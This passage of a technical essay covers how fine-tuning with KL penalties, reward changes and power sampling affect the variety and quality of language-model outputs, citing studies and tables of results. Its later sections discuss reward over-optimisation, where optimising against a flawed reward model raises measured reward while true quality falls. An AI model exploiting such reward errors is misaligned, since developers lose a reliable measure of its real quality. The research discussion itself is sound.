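For the rarer of two answers to catch up from odds of 1 to 9, its reward must be higher by

β · ln 9 ≈ 2.2β

With β = 0.01, an extra reward of 0.022 makes the rare answer as likely as the common one, and anything more makes it likelier. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a small simulation with two peaks, where the likelier peak had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the second peak would overtake the first when β fell to about 0.13, and in the simulation it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

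So a smaller β can sometimes increase variety. In the earlier example of the boy and his dog, the good ending started at 10% and scored 2 points more than the dull one. Lowering β to 2/ln 9, or about 0.91, makes the endings more varied, because at that point they are equally common. Lowering it further makes them less varied, because the good ending becomes the more common one. Fine-tuning can therefore add variety when the reward favours something the reference model rarely produces. When the reward favours what was already common, as it may if raters prefer familiar text, fine-tuning makes that output more common still and reduces variety.

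### How much variety a gain in quality costs

If the reference model's outputs are all equally likely, the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the reference equals the entropy that fine-tuning has removed. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of outputs, so fine-tuning divides that number by e raised to the divergence. If rewards are normally distributed and β equals their standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5 nats and the effective number falls by a factor of 1.6. Halving β raises the factor to 7.4. Four rounds at the original β bring the divergence to 8 nats and the factor to about 3,000.

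A model that began with a billion equally likely stories would still have over 300,000 after the losses from the four rounds, so a moderate tilt doesn't have to make a model repeat itself. However, the loss can be uneven. If the reference model called the boy Joe in one story out of 1,000, giving him that name every time would take only 6.9 nats. The remaining variety could be in details that readers barely notice.

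*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proposes a way to adjust this trade. The KL penalty has two parts:

−β · D(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y)

The first part rewards the model's entropy H, and the second rewards outputs that the reference model found likely. Giving the entropy its own weight α makes the optimum proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). With α = 2β, starting odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and reward gaps have a weaker effect. However, this also raises the relative probability of unlikely nonsense, much as a higher sampling temperature does.

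### Maximising expected reward alone

Some recent recipes for training with verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that all perfectly accurate models then have the same expected reward. A model that always gives the same right answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different right answers. Korbak and colleagues note that the second model is more useful even apart from its variety, because the spread of its answers measures its uncertainty.

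Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary training ends up at the narrow extreme. They analyse a simplified model with one adjustable score z for each possible outcome. Its probabilities p are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score at the rate

dz_i/dt = p_i · (r_i − average reward)

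The factor p_i appears because training samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more. Suppose a model gives a common right answer 45% of the time, a rare right answer 5% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. When errors have fallen to 1%, the equations give odds of about 80 to 1 between the two right answers, up from 9 to 1. The rare answer has dropped to 1.2%, although it earned the full reward every time it appeared. Under the tilted distribution, it would have risen to about 10%.

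The paper's claim that this collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm is too strong. The factor p_i comes from taking plain gradient steps in the scores. An update that changes each outcome's log-probability in proportion to its advantage over the average reward has no such factor and leaves odds of 9 to 1 unchanged. A language model also has no separate score for each answer, so training on one answer affects many others. The equations are best read as showing that training can destroy variety even when the objective doesn't require it.

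Random sampling can keep narrowing a model's outputs after the model has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of a language model, to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and then kept losing variety until 100 attempts at a problem produced only one distinct path. Random losses of variety accumulate in this setting, as they do when a model trains on its own output.

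### What the KL penalty protects

In the same experiments, a KL penalty preserved many distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. A stronger penalty preserved more paths and lowered accuracy further. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse. If the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimal model does too.

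This is correct, but the guarantee is weak because the penalty keeps every output possible without keeping it likely. In the example with odds of 22,000 to 1, a user would need about 15,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing the lower-scoring story. Wang and colleagues describe a similar limit, in which a penalty that stops a rare valid step from disappearing also stops it from becoming common.

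Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed penalty can't rule out concentration on one strategy, meaning a group of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. In their tests, each group roughly matched a recognisable method. Once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on that strategy. The theorem covers penalties based on KL divergence and on Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, training with either penalty still ended in a sudden loss of accuracy.

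With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective in theory narrows the range of outputs less. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the tilt approaches a filter that removes only the wrong answers, like the earlier rule against swearing. But a real model may be unable to represent this filtered distribution exactly, in which case it ends up with a different one.

Dymetman gives a toy example with five outputs, three of them right. One model is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The paper's figures imply that the second model scores higher on the penalised objective whenever β is below about 0.06, because its small gain in accuracy then outweighs its large loss of variety.

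This partly supports the usual account of mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the direction of the KL divergence is irrelevant for a model that can match its target, but it matters for a model that can't. Dymetman therefore suggests training towards the filtered distribution with a divergence that encourages the model to cover it, such as forward KL. Reverse KL won't work for that target because it is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers a nonzero probability.

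### Paying more for rare answers

If the target is too narrow, a developer can change the reward to make it wider. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). MARA takes the outputs in a training batch that score above a chosen threshold and picks the one the reference model finds likeliest, z. Each good output y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · log [ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

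Outputs below the threshold keep their usual rewards. For the geometric solution in the earlier example, the bonus is β · ln 9. Substituting the new reward into the tilt gives every good output the same probability.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to write either 1 or 2 at random, with equal rewards for each. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often while keeping their accuracy. This supports MARA, but it also suggests that the shape of the target doesn't fully explain the loss of variety. At the exact optimum, the odds between 1 and 2 would have stayed the same as in the starting model. Unless those odds were already extreme, training itself must have removed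 much of the variety, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues.

In a harder test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with one reward model to answer users' prompts and evaluated with a second on creative questions. The comparison algorithms were GRPO, which rewards each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt, and RLOO, which is similar.

| Training | Second model's reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
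|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA did better than the other two methods on reward and wording, but variety of meaning fell by 12% to 15% under all three. The rise from 4.0 to 4.6 kinds of answer is encouraging, though each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. In a drug-design test, MARA also found slightly more high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but their structures were not consistently more varied.

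Sinha and colleagues instead use inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of samples. This cancels the factor p_i. In their simplified model, the final probability of each outcome is then proportional to its reward, so equally good answers become equally common whatever their starting odds. They tested the method on Gemma-3 4B with puzzles for which they could list all the valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that the trained models found in repeated sampling.

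| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit observations | 9.5% | 61% |

Both versions had a KL penalty, so the gains came from the change in the reward. But the comparison doesn't include Gemma before training, so we can't tell how much variety GRPO had removed. Sinha and colleagues' most dramatic result, on a molecule task called ALL-AMIDE, deserves less weight. The new method found 1,478 good molecules and the standard one found 1. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran the standard method on a task of the same name, it found its first 100 in about 1,400 evaluations, well within the 5,000 that Sinha and colleagues allowed, so the setups must have differed in some important way.

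Inverse probability scaling relies on outcomes repeating. If a model writes 16 different stories, each has a frequency of one in 16, and the method multiplies every reward by the same number. To use it on stories, a developer would first have to decide which stories count as the same. The proportional target also suits right-or-wrong tasks better than graded ones. A mediocre answer with half the reward of an excellent one would appear half as often, and there may be many more mediocre answers than excellent ones.

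### Changing the divergence

A forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's outputs, has a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Two equally rewarded answers again keep their starting odds of 9 to 1, but unequal rewards change the odds much less than under reverse KL. For two stories that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.1, β = 0.01 gives odds of about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. With β = 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1, compared with more than 10⁴³ to 1.

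GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. Their formulas support this when rewards are equal, but when rewards differ slightly, the same formulas make the direction of the KL (forward or reverse) very important. Even so, a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee a varied model, because odds of 20 to 1 mean that one story appears 95% of the time.

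*The Choice of Divergence* uses forward KL differently. It samples eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model, then labels the prompts that the model usually gets right as "mastered" and uses the rest for exploration. Training on the exploration prompts uses reward alone. On the mastered prompts, a forward KL or JS loss trains the model to imitate the starting model's correct answers. This is close to what Dymetman recommends, since the target is a version of the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out.

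In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved in one attempt, when it always chose the most likely token, and the percentage it solved at least once in 16 randomly sampled attempts. Bird is the benchmark for the training task, and Spider tests the same skill on different databases.

| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
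|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL, mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS, mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| JS and reward, all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally on Bird, which is hard to explain if the direction of the divergence causes the narrowing. Forward KL was clearly better on Spider, and its lead was largest on mathematics, which this training didn't cover. The average mathematics score over repeated attempts was 60.4 before training, 61.0 after forward KL and 48.5 after reverse KL. That looks more like protection against forgetting old skills than variety among answers to the same question. The methods also differ in which prompts they apply the divergence to and whether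 they rehearse correct answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

In the last row of the table, using every prompt for both rehearsal and reward brought the 16-attempt score on Bird above the starting model's, but single-attempt accuracy was 5.4 percentage points lower than with the JS version that rehearsed only mastered prompts.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, DMPO calculates target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where r is an answer's reward and α is a temperature. It then penalises the model when the shares it assigns to those answers differ from the targets. The paper presents this loss as an approximation to forward KL, but it is the squared difference between the model's shares and the targets, which is the same if the two are swapped.

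The tests used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored solutions against those of a conventional algorithm. On text problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. On versions with pictures, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. DMPO also raised average accuracy on mathematics from 42.5% to 44.5%.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* infers from these gains in quality that the model explored more widely, but it doesn't count distinct solutions, and it reports lower entropy for the DMPO model than for the GRPO model. The method also measures the model's preferences by average log-probability per token, which can hide large differences in the probabilities of whole answers. With α = 1, two 400-token answers whose rewards differ by 0.1 match the target when their averages differ by 0.1, which makes one answer e⁴⁰ times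 as likely as the other. DMPO may well help models find better solutions, but these results provide little evidence that forward KL preserves variety.

*MaD-RL* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by training models to solve problems in several human or programming languages in chosen proportions. On the programming task, forward KL matched the chosen proportions best when they were even, and reverse KL did when they were concentrated on a few languages. Squared error did worst on the concentrated mixes. The paper concludes that the best divergence depends on the distribution the developer wants.

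### How much of the loss is avoidable

Much of the loss of variety looks avoidable when the valid answers are few enough to count. The two-number test and the Gemma puzzles show that changing the reward can keep, or perhaps create, a much wider range of right answers without a larger model or better preference data. Reinforcement learning therefore probably doesn't have to reduce a model to one answer.

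The case is much weaker for open-ended writing. The one relevant experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and its outputs became less varied in meaning even with MARA. Most of the other tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results for forward KL are hard to separate from the effects of rehearsal.

MARA's target may also suit prose poorly. It gives every acceptable text the same probability, and far more texts are clumsy than elegant. The bonus is largest for texts that are least likely under the reference model. If a reward model wrongly accepts a strange story, MARA would promote it more than a good story that the reference model often produces. A developer who wants more variety therefore needs a reward that stays accurate on unusual outputs.

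## Raising quality by sampling alone

A reward that stays accurate on unusual outputs is hard to build, so it's useful to know how far a model can exceed the quality of its data without one. The simplest method is to sample from a base model at a temperature below 1, which favours more likely tokens and needs no further training.

### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose a model learns chess by imitating thousands of players. In some position, each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten blunders at random, so each blunder has a 6% chance. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time. If the temperature is T, that probability becomes

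0.4^(1/T) / [ 0.4^(1/T) + 10 · 0.06^(1/T) ]

This is 82% at T = 0.5 and 99.5% at T = 0.25, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. In that limit, the model plays the best move every time, although no player in the data does and nothing in training marked that move as good.

Sampling at low temperature works here like a vote among the people the model imitates. The best move wins if it gets more votes than any single blunder, even without a majority.

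Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study when a model can earn a higher average reward than the best of the experts it imitates. They prove that a perfect imitator can't at temperature 1 if all the experts face the same situations equally often. Its outputs are an even mixture of theirs, so its average reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always makes the experts' most popular choice, so it can beat the best expert if the popular choices are better on average than that expert's. This can happen in a game where each expert plays well in some positions and randomly in the rest, because the random moves are spread across many options while the skilled moves agree.

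### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time, and never received the rules, a view of the board or any reward. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

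At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model with a cap of 1300 reached about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a 450-point lead means an expected score of about 93% against the strongest players in the training data, counting draws as half, and a 200-point lead means 76%. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

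The comparison with players' ratings matters because base models sampled at T = 1 can be worse than their data. Some of the improvement from a lower temperature could come from removing the model's own imitation errors, but that alone wouldn't take a model hundreds of rating points past every player it learned from.

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the lowest-rated model's moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is roughly what we'd expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

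The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players' mistakes are more alike, so a vote can't cancel them. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices were indeed less varied under the higher caps. However, the two models that beat their caps both reached only about 1500, so a network this small may be unable to play much better.

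The paper also reports that low temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. It stresses that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Experts who know different things

In a later experiment, reported in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled exactly what each source knew. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, invented experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false claims, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text expressing those beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

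This is a favourable case because each expert's errors were independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They also describe another way for a model to outperform every source, which relies on people writing mostly about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's. Each scores 60% on an even mix of questions. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator would be right

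0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 30% = 78%

of the time, even at T = 1. The model beats both experts because the text on each subject comes mostly from the person who knows it. But on a legal question it does no better than the legal text in its data, which is also right 78% of the time. So a model can know more than any of its authors and still be at the median of the data for every prompt. To rise above that median, something has to favour the better answers to the same question.

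### Sharpening whole outputs

Lowering the temperature is an imperfect way to hold a vote because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose that in some position 40% of players make the best move, a pawn move, and the other 60% split evenly among six knight moves. Knight moves start with N in chess notation, so a model that writes one character at a time gives N a 60% probability as the first character. At a temperature near zero, it always picks N and then plays a knight move that only 10% of players chose.

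The *power distribution* avoids this by comparing complete outputs. It raises the model's probability of each whole output y to a power α above 1 and rescales the results:

π_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum runs over every possible output y′. The table shows the result for the chess example.

| Method | Pawn move | Each knight move |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 40% | 10% |
| Temperature 1/2 | 31% | 11.5% |
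| Power distribution, α = 2 | 73% | 4.5% |

Temperature 1/2 squares the probability of each next character, so the odds that the first character is an N are 0.36 to 0.16. The power distribution squares the probability of each whole move, so the six knight moves get a weight of 0.01 each, against 0.16 for the pawn move. Something similar can happen in a maths problem if a vague first step is likely but leads to many different dead ends.

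*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the power distribution for the next token equals the low-temperature distribution with each token's weight multiplied by a correction. The correction is calculated by raising the probability of each possible continuation to the power α and adding the results. It is 1 for the pawn move, which has only one continuation, and 6 · (1/6)² = 1/6 for the knight moves. Real text has far too many continuations to add up, so software has to approximate the power distribution.

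### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced a method of approximating the power distribution with a language model, without a reward or answer key. The method writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random point in the answer so far, rewrites everything after that point and compares the probabilities of the two versions. A rewrite that is more likely under the power distribution has a better chance of replacing the original. The method repeats this step ten times per block, which generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on a typical maths answer.

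They used α = 4 and compared the results with those of the same models trained with GRPO on maths problems with verifiable rewards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics. The first three columns show the percentage correct on competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The last shows the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo on general requests, as judged by GPT-4-turbo.

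| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

Power sampling never checks an answer, yet on MATH500 it got 87% of GRPO's improvement over ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone got 67%, without extra compute. Any claim about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model should therefore use the base model at a low temperature as the baseline.

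Karan and Du's most dramatic comparison deserves less weight because GRPO had made the model worse. On programming problems, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 21.3% before training, 13.4% after GRPO, and 73.2% with power sampling instead. The general requests are the closest of these tests to preference fine-tuning, and the differences on them are small. Those differences are also weak evidence about preference training, since GRPO had trained only on mathematics.

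### Likelihood as its own reward

Power sampling turns out to be closely related to preference fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider the usual reward with a KL penalty, but use the reference model's own log-probability of an output as the reward. The tilted distribution is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( log π_ref(y) / β ) = π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

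This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Sampling from it is equivalent to perfectly fine-tuning the model to favor outputs that already have high probability under it.

Sharpening raises average quality if more likely answers tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α rises, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-probability under the current power distribution. As a check, they applied power sampling to a network with random weights. The network assigned higher probability to the resulting outputs, but it still got every maths problem wrong.

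Developers can also train the sharpening into the model, so that it doesn't take extra computation with every answer. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this with a method that needs only the questions. On 250 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with a single answer and 79.2% with a power sampler that developed 16 candidates in parallel. After training, it scored 78.4% with a single answer. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with their method and with GRPO, using the same small budget for each. The model trained with their method scored 3.75 points higher on MATH500, though the difference was within two standard errors.

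As Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training signal, even rewards unrelated to correctness, so results from other models matter more. Lowering the temperature raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 65.5% to 82.0% on MATH500, and their training brought it to 84.0%. A lower temperature added only 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned. It added nothing for a DeepSeek model already trained with verifiable rewards, although their training still added 4.4 points. Earlier fine-tuning had probably already done much of the sharpening that a lower temperature provides.

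### What the samplers actually do

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that existing samplers don't come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. They found that Karan and Du's method mostly accepts any rewrite that is more likely than the original. They also examined Power-SMC, which generates many candidate answers in parallel and regularly replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones. In a run with 64 candidates, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings.

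They then tried simpler ways of choosing likely answers. One method generates a batch of answers at low temperature and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another generates 16 answers at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most likely. They also fine-tuned each model towards the true power distribution with α = 4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500.

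| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Likeliest of a batch | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Copying the likeliest partial answers | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

On each model, the better of the two simple methods came within about a point of Power-SMC or slightly beat it, though the other sometimes trailed it by about three points. Tomihari and Sato's results support the same conclusion. They drew four low-temperature answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and picked the most likely one, which was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from power sampling.

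Talwar and colleagues conclude that sampling faithfully from the power distribution beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task. The clearest gain was on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also rose from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. Phi gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits both the covariance result and the gains Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found on models specialised for mathematics. The best result here came from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so it doesn't show how much sampling alone can improve a base model.

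On the only base model in the test, fine-tuning towards the power distribution failed because the answers became far too short. Every extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 10-token answer is about 13,000 times as likely as a particular 100-token one. Raising the probabilities to the power α = 4 increases that ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoid this with a correction that stops a candidate from gaining weight by finishing early, so they no longer aim for exactly the power distribution.

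### When likely text is not good text

Likelihood is a useful guide in mathematics because sound reasoning tends to be predictable, but in fiction it can favour the dullest version of a story. Suppose a story involves 100 small choices, and writers take the common option 90% of the time at each one. A typical human story then contains about ten uncommon choices. The most likely story contains none, which is true of only about one in 38,000 human stories. A model that always produced the most likely story would be bland and unlike its data, even if it had learned that data perfectly.

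The most likely output can also be broken. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) illustrates this with an imagined television signal in which one frame in 1,000 is blank. If more than 1,000 different pictures could plausibly come next, the blank frame is more likely than any one of them. The same could happen with text. Suppose one writing prompt in 1,000 on the web has nothing after it, and the others lead to about a million equally likely stories. A model that imitated this data perfectly would return a blank page 0.1% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution would do so about half the time with α = 2, and almost always with α = 4. Lowering the temperature token by token is cruder but can be safer, because it avoids this problem as long as some opening word is more likely than stopping immediately.

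Such failures occur in practice. According to Yoshida, Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that a translation model's most likely output was empty for 51.8% of sentences. They blamed errors in the model, but Yoshida argues that even a small amount of noise in the training data could produce the same result in a perfect model. Yoshida's thesis also describes experiments in which searching for likely text made GPT-2 repeat itself, and others in which people's ratings of its samples rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. Wiher and colleagues found in 2022 that more likely translations and summaries tended to be better, while more likely stories tended to be worse. These models are old, but the arguments about blandness and empty outputs don't depend on how good the model is.

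Yoshida suggests looking for the most likely output that isn't empty, repetitive or otherwise broken. This works, but it brings back a simple judgment of quality.

Lowering the temperature can reduce quality when many people make the same error, even if there is only one right answer. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move, but 45% make the same mistake. A model that imitates them plays the best move 40% of the time at T = 1 and almost never at a temperature near zero. Training on more games by similar players wouldn't help, because the mistake would be just as common in those games.

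A reward can overturn this vote. Under the tilted distribution, the best move becomes more likely than the trap when its reward exceeds the trap's by more than β · ln(45/40), or about 0.12β. Preference fine-tuning can therefore correct a popular mistake that sampling would make more common, provided the raters don't make the same mistake.

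## What the learned reward measures

Even if the raters make no mistakes, a reward model predicts their judgments imperfectly. The theorem about the tilted distribution guarantees only that measured reward goes up. How much quality improves depends on how closely reward and quality agree, especially on the unusual outputs that training makes more likely.

### A reward that is partly right

Suppose reward and true quality both follow a normal distribution across the reference model's outputs, with a correlation of 0.5. If we measure both in standard deviations from their means, outputs with reward r have an average quality of 0.5r. The tilt raises the mean reward by 1/β, so it raises the mean quality by 0.5/β and leaves the spread unchanged.

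With β = 1, the fine-tuned model's median output is at the 84th percentile of the reference model's outputs by reward, but only at the 69th by quality. Its win rate on quality against the reference model is 64%, and 31% of its outputs fall below the reference median. With a perfect reward, these figures would be 76% and 16%. Gaining one standard deviation in quality takes β = 0.5 and 2 nats of KL divergence, four times the divergence needed with a perfect reward. In general, a correlation of ρ between reward and quality multiplies the quality gain by ρ and the divergence needed for a given gain by 1/ρ².

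A reward model with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 ranks two random outputs correctly two thirds of the time, by the formula 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Training harder against it never makes the outputs worse, despite these ranking errors.

Rarer errors can do more damage. Suppose instead that the reward model is perfect except for one output in 10,000, which has a serious flaw that the reward model scores as a great strength, putting the output six standard deviations above the mean. This reward model ranks only about 0.02% of pairs wrongly. Lowering β improves the fine-tuned model's outputs at first but eventually makes most of them seriously flawed. The flawed share is 2% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.5.

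### Over-optimisation

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Measuring it directly would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. As they optimised a GPT-3 model against each smaller reward model, the gold model's scores for the GPT-3 model's outputs first rose and then fell.

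With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

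The first term matches the simple case above, where quality rises by ρ · √2 · d. The second term has no counterpart in that case. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score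 and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Two of the results limit what a developer can infer from the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a given divergence, such as 10 nats, doesn't indicate the same degree of over-optimisation in both methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

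Collecting new comparisons during training should help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds.

The experiment is old, and its numbers don't transfer to current models. It also treated the gold model as right by definition, so it leaves out the errors real raters can make by choosing an answer that only appears to be what they want.

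The rise and fall also appears in other settings, including methods without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

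Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Surprisingly, within each model size, a model's win rate had no clear relationship with how accurately its implied rewards ranked the preference pairs. The two imaginary reward models above suggest that this is because accuracy on typical pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the highest-scoring outputs. The model that was wrong about a third of pairs was safe to optimise, unlike the one that was wrong about 0.02% of them.

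### When best-of-n suffers

Sriraman and Block make this precise for best-of-n. They define ε as the share of pairs of typical outputs that the reward model ranks wrongly, and compare best-of-n with any target model a developer might hope to match. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for what n draws can't reach)

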